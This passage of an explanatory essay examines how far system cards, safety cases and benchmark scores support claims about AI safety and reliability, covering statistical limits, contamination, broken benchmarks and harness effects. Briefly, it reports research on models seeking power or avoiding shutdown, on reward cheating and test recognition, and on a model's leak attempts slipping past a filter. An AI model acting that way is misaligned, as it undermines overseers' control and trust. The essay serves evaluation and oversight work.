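The natural conclusion is that Opus 5 adds little risk to what Anthropic had already accepted. Each premise behind this conclusion depends on judgement as well as test results. A model can be better at one thing and worse at another, so someone has to weigh the two to make an "overall" claim. Someone also has to decide which odd behaviours are concerning and which pattern of results deserves the grade "very low". Other people could grade the same results differently.

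The comparison saves work and is a reasonable argument, but any mistake in assessing Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. Anthropic had also compared two earlier models with stronger ones. In the May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, it concluded that the model did not advance the frontier of capability. In the June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, it concluded the same and rated that model's alignment risk very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models".

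The chain has to end in a model for which there is no evidence from a stronger one. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. In the same card, it attributed part of its assessment to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Such disclosures can matter even if nobody reruns a test. If they make Anthropic less sure about Fable 5, they should also make it less sure about Opus 5, even though Opus 5's scores haven't changed.

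Judgement of this kind takes time, and at least one insider thinks it isn't getting enough. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports on an Atlantic piece by David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports before he left the company. Robinson wrote that OpenAI was moving from launch to launch without the care he believes the work needs. This is only his account, and it may not apply to other companies.

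### Safety cases

Anthropic uses the UK institute's definition of a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety case has to explain how the results support the conclusion, while a system card can leave the reader to work that out.

Suppose the law firm wants to show that its summariser won't leak confidential terms. It might argue that the model tries to send text outside the firm in at most one task in 1,000 and that a filter misses at most one such attempt in 50, so the leak rate is at most one in 50,000. A critic could then challenge each part by asking whether the test tasks resembled real ones, or whether the filter is more likely to miss the subtler attempts the model makes when a contract contains a planted instruction. If it is, the filter's average miss rate is the wrong number to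 multiply by.

The idea comes from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that a safety case shows that a system is acceptably safe *in a given context*, so the firm would need a new one before letting its summariser send emails. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" means that the risk is not unacceptable, which people have to judge even when the argument estimates the risk.

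Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. Its ideal safety case would still put a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but that bound would rest on evidence and argument about the particular system, not on a theorem about how the system learned.

In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. It set out guidelines for what the documents should cover:

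- **Technical safeguards.** Developers should avoid rewarding the model for cheating, track whether it recognises tests, seal off the training environment and monitor what the model does there.
- **Operations.** Staff should record dissenting views, and senior leaders in research and safety should approve the run.
- **Incidents.** The developer should find the cause of any misaligned behaviour and disclose what happened.

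*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, notes that the guidelines apply to training, not to internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Mowshowitz thinks that following every guideline would be a great improvement but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries, among other things, about the reliance on lists, because a developer can guard against every risk on its list and still have no safeguard against one that nobody thought of.

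By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before public release. During training, when OpenAI knows least about how the model will behave, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It relies more on the model's alignment as access widens.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to run and document adversarial tests, but not to prove that they are safe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly describes processes for assessing and reducing risk.

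More recently, OpenAI has proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set threshold of capability, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December. OpenAI would base the thresholds on *perplexity*, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. The pretraining bounds limit this same loss, but under OpenAI's proposal a low value would be a reason to demand more evidence of safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

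## How much can a passed test prove?

A held-out test has a theorem behind it too, namely Hoeffding's inequality. Someone who relies on a test is therefore still relying on a mathematical guarantee, but one with different conditions:

1. The testers drew the items independently from the distribution of cases that the model will meet in use.
2. Nobody used the items, or the model's results on them, to build, choose or adjust the model.
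3. There are enough items to support the claim.

Benchmark items may not represent real use. But if the law firm's 1,000 contracts are a fair sample of its later work, the clean record is stronger evidence the more contracts it covers.

### The rule of three

A record without a single error allows a sharper limit than the 3.9% that Hoeffding's inequality gave. If the model fails on each contract with probability p, the chance that it gets n independent contracts right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the more surprising a flawless record becomes. To find the failure rate at which a flawless record would have only a 5% chance, set

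(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and take logarithms of both sides. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 flawless summaries, the statisticians' *rule of three* gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the model's failure rate, at 95% confidence. One error among the 1,000 would raise the limit to about 0.47%. The 95% means that a model that failed more than 0.3% of the time would pass such a test less than once in 20 attempts. It isn't the probability that this model's failure rate is below 0.3%. That probability also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the test.

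A firm that handles 2,000 contracts a year could probably accept a failure rate of up to 0.3%, which would mean about six bad summaries a year. But for a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users, the same limit would allow up to 3.6 million failures a week if each user made one request. The true number may be far lower, but 1,000 trials without a failure aren't enough to show that.

It takes about 3 million flawless trials to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. Even then, the chatbot could fail 1,200 times a week. In general, a flawless test can show that a system will average less than one failure only over a third as many cases as were tested.

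The n in these formulas counts independent trials. If the 1,000 contracts came from only 50 templates and the model handles every contract from a template the same way, the firm has effectively run 50 trials, and its limit is 6%.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers who build aircraft and reactors faced this arithmetic long before language models existed. A common requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

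In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing for such rates would take. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

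Removing bugs as they appear doesn't help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. They extended the trend and found that the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and that the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years to appear. A bad repair can also make the program worse. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except another long run without failures.

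A contract summariser handles inputs less often than a flight controller, which makes it easier to test in one respect. A flight controller handles about ten inputs a second, so its failure rate per input must be extremely low. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month, each taking a tenth of a second to test, could meet the same standard after about 16 days of testing. A developer can also run many copies of a language model at once, so producing 3 million summaries is feasible.

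Checking the summaries is harder. If a lawyer needs ten minutes per summary, 3 million of them would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 lawyers working for a year. An automatic checker would be cheaper but would make its own errors. If it misses half of all failures at random, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles. If it always misses a certain kind of failure, the test can't set any upper limit on how often that kind occurs.

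### Odds of another clean record

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with no prior opinion should conclude from a run without failures. They used *Bayesian* statistics, in which a person starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates those probabilities on the evidence. For a person with no useful prior knowledge, after a clean run of length t₀, the probability of a further clean run of length t is

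t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a run without errors, there is therefore an even chance that the next run of the same length will also be free of errors. After 1,000 perfect summaries, the partner has about a 99.9% chance that the next one will be perfect, but only about a 50% chance that the next 1,000 all will be.

She could do better if she had good reason before the test to expect the model to be reliable, perhaps because the vendor's earlier models had all been reliable. Littlewood and Strigini examined this kind of argument too. If a method has succeeded n times out of n and we started with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five good models in a row, the chance that the sixth is good would be about 86%. That figure holds only if the sixth was made in the same way as the others and for similar work, and a new model usually differs from its predecessors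 in several ways.

Combining the two sources of evidence helps only to a limited extent. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. A failure-free test would satisfy them only if they practically believed the claim already. So when people trust that a failure is extremely rare, most of that trust must come from something other than the test.

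Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic message still valid. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation and the checker could be trusted. They also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. None of these results rules out claims about moderate failure rates. For example, a few thousand trials can support a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000, if the trials meet the other conditions.

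In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues apply the Bayesian approach to language models. They define reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, under a stated mix of tasks. For four models, they estimated an 80% to 87% chance of success on the next task. Even if a model's success rate were known to be 87%, its chance of ten successes in a row would be only about 25%.

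Their method, HIP-LLM, lets results on one kind of task inform the estimate for a related kind, such as two types of programming. It also accepts a range of starting opinions and returns a range of answers, so an assessor doesn't have to defend one exact prior. In a simulation where the true success rate was 58.6%, HIP-LLM's central estimates ran from 57.1% to 57.5%, while the simplest Bayesian model gave 57.3%. Both were slightly low because they weighted the tasks by test-set size rather than actual use, and this weighting affected the estimates more than the choice of method did.

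GPT-4o's overall success rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks, because it scored 91% on one reading test and 55% on another. These scores imply an overall rate of about 87% if 10% of a user's tasks resemble the harder test, and about 59% if 90% do. The same change in mix would lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate only from 89% to 85%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that every task starts in a new chat with no memory of earlier ones. They say agents that carry memory between tasks need a different kind of model.

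### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show how close a model came to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request may have had a one-in-ten chance of complying or a one-in-a-billion chance, and it passes either way. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to estimate risks that a small test would probably not reveal.

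For each test query, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They can calculate the chance of one specific answer directly from the model's token probabilities, or they can sample many answers and count. They then look only at the worst queries. *Extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the highest flood in a century, suggests how the worst value should grow as the number of queries rises. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. For large n, the method assumes

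−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants that the researchers fit to the ten worst test queries.

Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-100 chance. These chances are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², so going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 halves the exponent. If the exponent halves again with each further tenfold step, one query in 10,000 will have at least a one-in-ten chance, and one in 100,000 a chance of nearly one in three.

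With one answer to each query, the 1,000-query test would almost certainly show no failures. The rule of three would then allow for up to 300 failures in 100,000 queries, while the forecast would be about five. The forecast therefore warns of failures that the test missed, but puts their number far below the rule of three's limit. However, it requires an assumption about the shape of the curve, which the rule of three doesn't need.

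Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on several older Claude models. In one set of experiments, they generated up to 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of just the worst ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low matter more than ones that are too high, since they would lead a developer to release a model that is more dangerous than she thinks.

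Jones and colleagues also tested whether unusual instructions from a business customer could make a model choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. Their forecast for the worst set of instructions was off by an average of 5 percentage points. However, the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and they caution that its answers may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who adapts to the model's refusals breaks that assumption. The forecasts also assume that the ten worst queries already lie on the curve, and those ten will not reveal a rare trigger unlike anything in the sample. Jones and colleagues checked the method only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect it to work for much larger ones, but going from 1,000 queries to 1.2 billion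 would mean extrapolating by a factor of more than a million.

### Using the same test again and again

All these calculations fail if the test results helped shape the model. In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues pointed out that this can easily happen even when nobody trains on the test items. A researcher who only borrows ideas from published models still lets some information from the test set into the design, because people tend to publish the models that scored well.

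An attack that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described in 2015 shows how much repeated submissions can inflate a test score. The attacker submits 1,000 lists of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are secret. About half the lists score slightly above 50% by luck. The attacker keeps those lists and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each list is right slightly more often than wrong on these questions, and the vote adds up the small advantages. The combined answers score about 71%, but the vote would get only about half of any new questions right because the lists are random guesses. In general, the false advantage grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of submissions to questions.

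Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, a defence for public competitions. The organisers keep the answers on their own server and report a new score only if it beats the best earlier one by a clear margin. The attacker then can't tell the slightly lucky lists from the slightly unlucky ones.

The Ladder can't help when a model's designers have already seen years of published scores. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) apply the idea behind the compression bounds to that case. They imagine a referee who knew everything about the field when the test set was created and has been asleep ever since. They ask how many bits it would take to tell this referee how to build the model from the training data. Anything the designers learned from the test set must be in those bits, so a short description limits how much they could have overfitted, no matter how many models they tried.

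A blog post on the method, *Rip van Winkle's Razor, a Simple New Estimate for Adaptive Data Analysis*, applies it to ResNet-152, an image classifier that left the correct label out of its five best guesses for 4.49% of ImageNet's test pictures. Describing the classifier took 1,032 bits, which puts its true error at no more than about 9.5%. The bit count depends on debatable choices about what the sleeping referee knows. Even so, the compression bound is useful here because it supplements the test score by limiting how far the true error can exceed it.

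### The ImageNet replication

A more direct way to check for overfitting is to collect new test items and see whether scores fall. Benjamin Recht and colleagues did this in 2019 for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. According to the blog post on Rip van Winkle's Razor, error rates were as much as 10 to 15 percentage points higher on the new pictures.

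The drop more likely came from the new pictures being harder in some way, despite the care that went into choosing them, than from the overfitting that statisticians had predicted. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test pictures, the most recent models should have dropped the most. But Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that the models finished in a very similar order on the new pictures. Even models older than ImageNet, which nobody could have tuned to its test set, showed a comparable drop.

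A follow-up study of about 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, avoided this problem because the organisers had kept back a second set of items from the same source as the public ones. The study found little sign of overfitting.

These results suggest that a benchmark is better for choosing between models than for predicting how often a model will fail. The people who collected the new pictures deliberately copied the old procedure, and error rates still rose by many points. A firm that had relied on the published error rate would have badly underestimated the errors on the new pictures, although the published ranking would still have been right.

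### Test questions in the training data

Unlike those image classifiers, language models train on much of the public web, where many benchmarks are posted with their answers. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes this contamination as nearly inevitable because developers now use almost all the text they can find. Test items can also enter the training data during post-training, if someone adds them deliberately or unknowingly copies them from another dataset.

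A developer can look for contamination by searching the training data for test items. The developers of Llama 2 found contamination in more than 16% of MMLU samples, according to *MMBench-Live* (2026). Suppose 16% of a test's items are contaminated, and a model gets all of them right and scores 80% overall. Its score on the remaining items is then about 76%. The effect is harder to judge when nobody knows which items leaked.

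Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, so they check whether the model has memorised the test. They can give it the first half of a test question and see whether it produces the second half word for word. They can also compare the probability it assigns to the test items in their published order with the probability it assigns to the same items shuffled. If the order is arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the file shouldn't consistently give the published order a higher probability. Either check can provide strong evidence of contamination, but a model that passes both may still have learned the answers from a paraphrase or a translation.

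Researchers can write new questions instead of trying to detect whether a model has memorized the old ones. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI wrote about 1,000 school arithmetic problems, called GSM1k, to match an older public set called GSM8K. Some models scored several points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. Contamination had therefore raised some models' scores on the older set, but it didn't explain the best models' success.

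*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect by deliberately contaminating a model. The experimenters fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on three sets of examples and tested it on six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics.

| Training examples | Average score | Score on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean | 42.5% | 21.7% |
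| 10,000 clean, plus three copies of all six benchmarks | 53.3% | 40.0% |
| 1.2 million clean | 61.2% | 60.0% |

Fewer than 4,000 copied examples raised the average score by nearly 11 points. But the contaminated model still got almost half the answers wrong, so seeing an item three times is far from enough to ensure that a model memorises it. The best scores came from the largest clean set, so a high score alone is not evidence of contamination.

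More recent evidence suggests that the problem is getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) checked models against 20 benchmarks and found that some could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers without being given them in the prompt. Some of these were *base models*, which have had no post-training, so the items must have been in the pretraining text. When the researchers gave no credit for the leaked items, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. This correction is harsh, because a model might have solved some of those items anyway. Still, the change in ranking matters. The ImageNet results suggested that a ranking can survive even when the scores are off, but that requires the error to affect all models about equally, and contamination helps only the models trained on the answers.

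Test data can also give away answers that a model hasn't memorised. Sculley and colleagues, most of whom work at Kaggle, describe a contest to find artificial "alien" signals hidden in real radio-telescope recordings. The organisers had generated the signals at a lower numerical precision than the recordings. The resulting rounding errors changed the averages very slightly, but a program could have used that difference to tell the two apart and score well.

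Sculley and colleagues recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over the internet. They also want tests to consist of tasks unlike anything the model has seen. That is a sensible way to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks, but it conflicts with the sampling condition. If most of the firm's leases follow a template that is common online, the model's familiarity with the template helps with the firm's work, and a test without such leases would underestimate its performance.

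The firm's contracts are private, so they were probably not in the training data of the model it buys. But if the firm runs the test through the vendor's website, it sends the vendor all 1,000 contracts, along with any corrections its lawyers type into the chat. Unless the vendor's terms forbid training on customers' data, the vendor may train the next version on them, and the firm will need new contracts to test it.

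## Do benchmarks measure what people rely on models to do?

A law firm that tests a model on its own contracts knows that the test resembles its work. Most buyers can only consult published benchmark scores, which are based on tasks that somebody else chose. If a model scores 80% on a set of programming problems, a law firm relying on that score needs a reason to think it is relevant to how well the model will summarise a lease.

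Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. They can't observe intelligence directly, so they set puzzles and treat the score as a sign of it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score supports a claim about the ability (the "construct") that the test is supposed to measure, such as intelligence or reasoning.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the psychologists' methods to benchmarks. They write M(F) for the measured scores of a set of models F, and I for the claim that someone wants to draw from those scores. The scores don't imply the claim without further assumptions, A:

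M(F) ∧ A → I

On this account, validity is a property of the claim, not the test, because the same score can be good evidence for one claim and worthless for another. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe five inferences that people draw from scores, each with its own assumptions.

| Inference | What someone concludes | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would do as well on more items of the same kind | The items are independent of the model, i.i.d. and numerous enough |
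| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up across related problems, data and scoring rules |
| Conceptualisation | It would do as well at the task itself | The problems describe the task, the data represent it and the scoring rule reflects success |
| Predictability | The best score so far is close to the best possible | The models are varied, the data plentiful, and no relevant information is missing |
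| Decision | Someone should act on the score | The rule for acting reflects costs and benefits, treats groups fairly and has no bad side effects |

A held-out test needs the conditions for generalisation, so even a perfect one meets only the conditions in the first row. More ambitious claims need the conditions in more of the rows. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a comparison from the testing theorist Michael Kane, in which a claim is like a bridge that can fail if one span fails, even when the others are sound. They add that their conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so a claim may hold under weaker ones.

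### SWE-bench Verified, assumption by assumption

For about eighteen months, developers treated SWE-bench Verified as a standard test of programming ability. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real *issue*, a bug report or request posted about one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and the issue, and writes a change to the code. It passes if the change satisfies automated tests that it never sees. Some check that the change fixes the issue, and others check that everything else still works.

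The claim people would like to draw is that a model scoring 60% can resolve 60% of real issues in open-source software.

It is already hard to generalise from the benchmark score. Models have seen some of the answers in training, which breaks the first condition. The problems are also not a random sample of issues, because OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 candidates and remove those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. If the 500 problems were independent, the Hoeffding margin would be 5.5 percentage points. But they come from only 12 projects, so a cautious estimate of how the model would do on a new project counts each project as one example, which widens the margin to 35 points.

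How high a model scores on one benchmark does not predict how high it will score on another. SWE-bench Pro has the same design as SWE-bench Verified but longer tasks, and according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, its 731 public tasks cover four programming languages instead of one. The best models solved about a quarter of these tasks when the best score on Verified was at least 75%. A harder test should produce lower scores, so the gap is not a criticism of either benchmark, but it does mean that the 75% described performance on Verified rather than on programming problems in general.

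What counts as success on a coding benchmark depends heavily on its automated tests, which can reject good code or accept bad code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the first kind of error. The company took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests check fixes for three issues because the original programmer had fixed them together, but the model is given a description of only one.

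The 82 problems (59.4% of 138) make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that fixed every issue properly without having seen the tests would therefore probably score only about 84%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, mentions an earlier error-rate estimate of 5–10% in *SWE-bench Verified* and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

This also undermines the predictability inference. In the six months before the audit, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which could have looked like a limit of the models. Broken problems could account for up to 16 of the 19 points between that score and 100%. The same number of broken problems would hardly have mattered when models solved only a tenth of the set, so a benchmark's errors distort its results most when models do well on it.

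The evaluation organisation METR studied the second kind of error in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these changes, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and nobody told them who had written what.

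The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores (standard error 2.7 points). Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others failed to fix the issue or broke other code.

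METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different today.

METR also checked for good changes that the tests had rejected, and found them for only one of 27 issues. That is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, perhaps because OpenAI examined problems that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests should be most common, while many of the failures in METR's sample may have been ordinary mistakes by weaker models. Twenty-seven issues are also too few to establish how often tests reject good changes.

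The last inference is from a score to a decision about how to use the model. Suppose a company decides to let any model that scores above 80% change its software without human review. Even if the score perfectly measured how often the model fixes an issue, the rule wouldn't account for the harm a bad fix can do, and an error in a payroll system does more harm than one in a lunch menu. The rule could also give vendors a reason to train their models to pass this particular test.

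### Faults in the replacement tests

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro when it gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks checked in two ways. AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a separate audit of the full set, reports a lower share of unsolvable tasks, 15–24%.

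By then the best model scored 80.3%. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 72.6%, so at least 7.7 points of the best model's score came from broken tasks. By the engineers' higher count, at least 14.4 points did. A model can pass a broken task with an incomplete fix if the tests check too little, which the engineers judged to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. It might also guess an unstated requirement or remember it from training. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

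Both SWE-bench sets reuse material that programmers wrote for each other, and OpenAI blames many of the faults on this. A programmer who writes a test for her own change has no reason to allow for other ways of making it. Benchmarks made of new problems can have many errors too. FrontierMath is a set of original problems by expert mathematicians, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The count rose after people checked the flags, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42%.

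| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists the corrections in its changelog. If every corrected error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version.

In both cases, AI models helped to find the faults. OpenAI says checking like this used to be too expensive to do at scale, so some older benchmarks that nobody has rechecked may contain as many errors. The law firm has a similar problem. If its lawyers wrote a reference summary of each contract and graded the AI's summary against it, the AI would be marked wrong for getting a clause right whenever the lawyers had made a mistake.

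### A review of 445 benchmarks

Programming and mathematics should be easy to benchmark, because there is usually a fact about whether the code works or the answer is right. Many benchmarks claim to measure something vaguer. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how benchmark makers justify such claims. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model screened out most of those. Then 29 experts read the remaining articles and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

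- 78% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness".
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.
- 16% used statistical tests or gave any estimate of uncertainty when comparing models.

The other 47% may still have made good benchmarks, since a test can be valid even if nobody has argued for it. When two reviewers read the same article, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, benchmark makers often haven't tried to show that a score supports a claim about "reasoning".

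A test can miss part of an ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of the mathematics competition AIME. Students take it without calculators, so the problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore doesn't predict how a model will do with large numbers. A test can also measure something irrelevant. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a strict format, such as JSON, and a model that knows the answer can lose marks for formatting.

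Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, as an example. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems but doubtful as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and nobody has separated the two.

Freiesleben and Zezulka think that more data won't be enough to measure a general ability like reasoning without a theory of what the ability is, how it relates to other abilities and which behaviour reveals it. Psychologists have spent decades developing such theories for people, but it is unclear whether any of them apply to language models. So people who trust a model because of its scores can do without a theorem about how it learned, but they still need some account of what the test measures. The partner needs less of this than most, because she wants to know how well the model summarises contracts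 and can test that directly.

### One model, two scores

A benchmark always tests a model together with software that presents the tasks, passes on the model's answers, runs its tools and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. Researchers call this software a *harness* or *scaffold*.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, so that the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives two scores for the same model in September 2026:

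| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to write | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with long histories condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score in the standard harness with reasoning at the maximum. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. Sol completed all six levels with the two settings switched on.

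On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, so Astra's score was eight times Sol's. Many news reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which did not come from that harness, and this made Astra look about thirteen times better. TNW admits that its own coverage made the same mistake.

Each of Astra's two scores is useful for a different purpose. Someone comparing models from several companies has reason to prefer the standard harness, because it runs them all the same way. A customer who will use Astra through OpenAI's own software, with both settings on, learns more from the adapter score. In safety tests, a developer who measures a dangerous ability with the standard harness could badly underestimate what the model can do for a user with better software.

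The harness affects scores outside games too. When Epoch upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, existing models' scores rose significantly. The firm should therefore ask which harness produced a score, and test the model inside the product its lawyers will use. A summariser that reads a 200-page contract in pieces may miss a definition on page 3 that the same model would have used if given the whole document.

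### Novices in a biology laboratory

People often rely on a model to help them do something, and a test of the model alone doesn't measure how well it helps. In early 2025, when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them.

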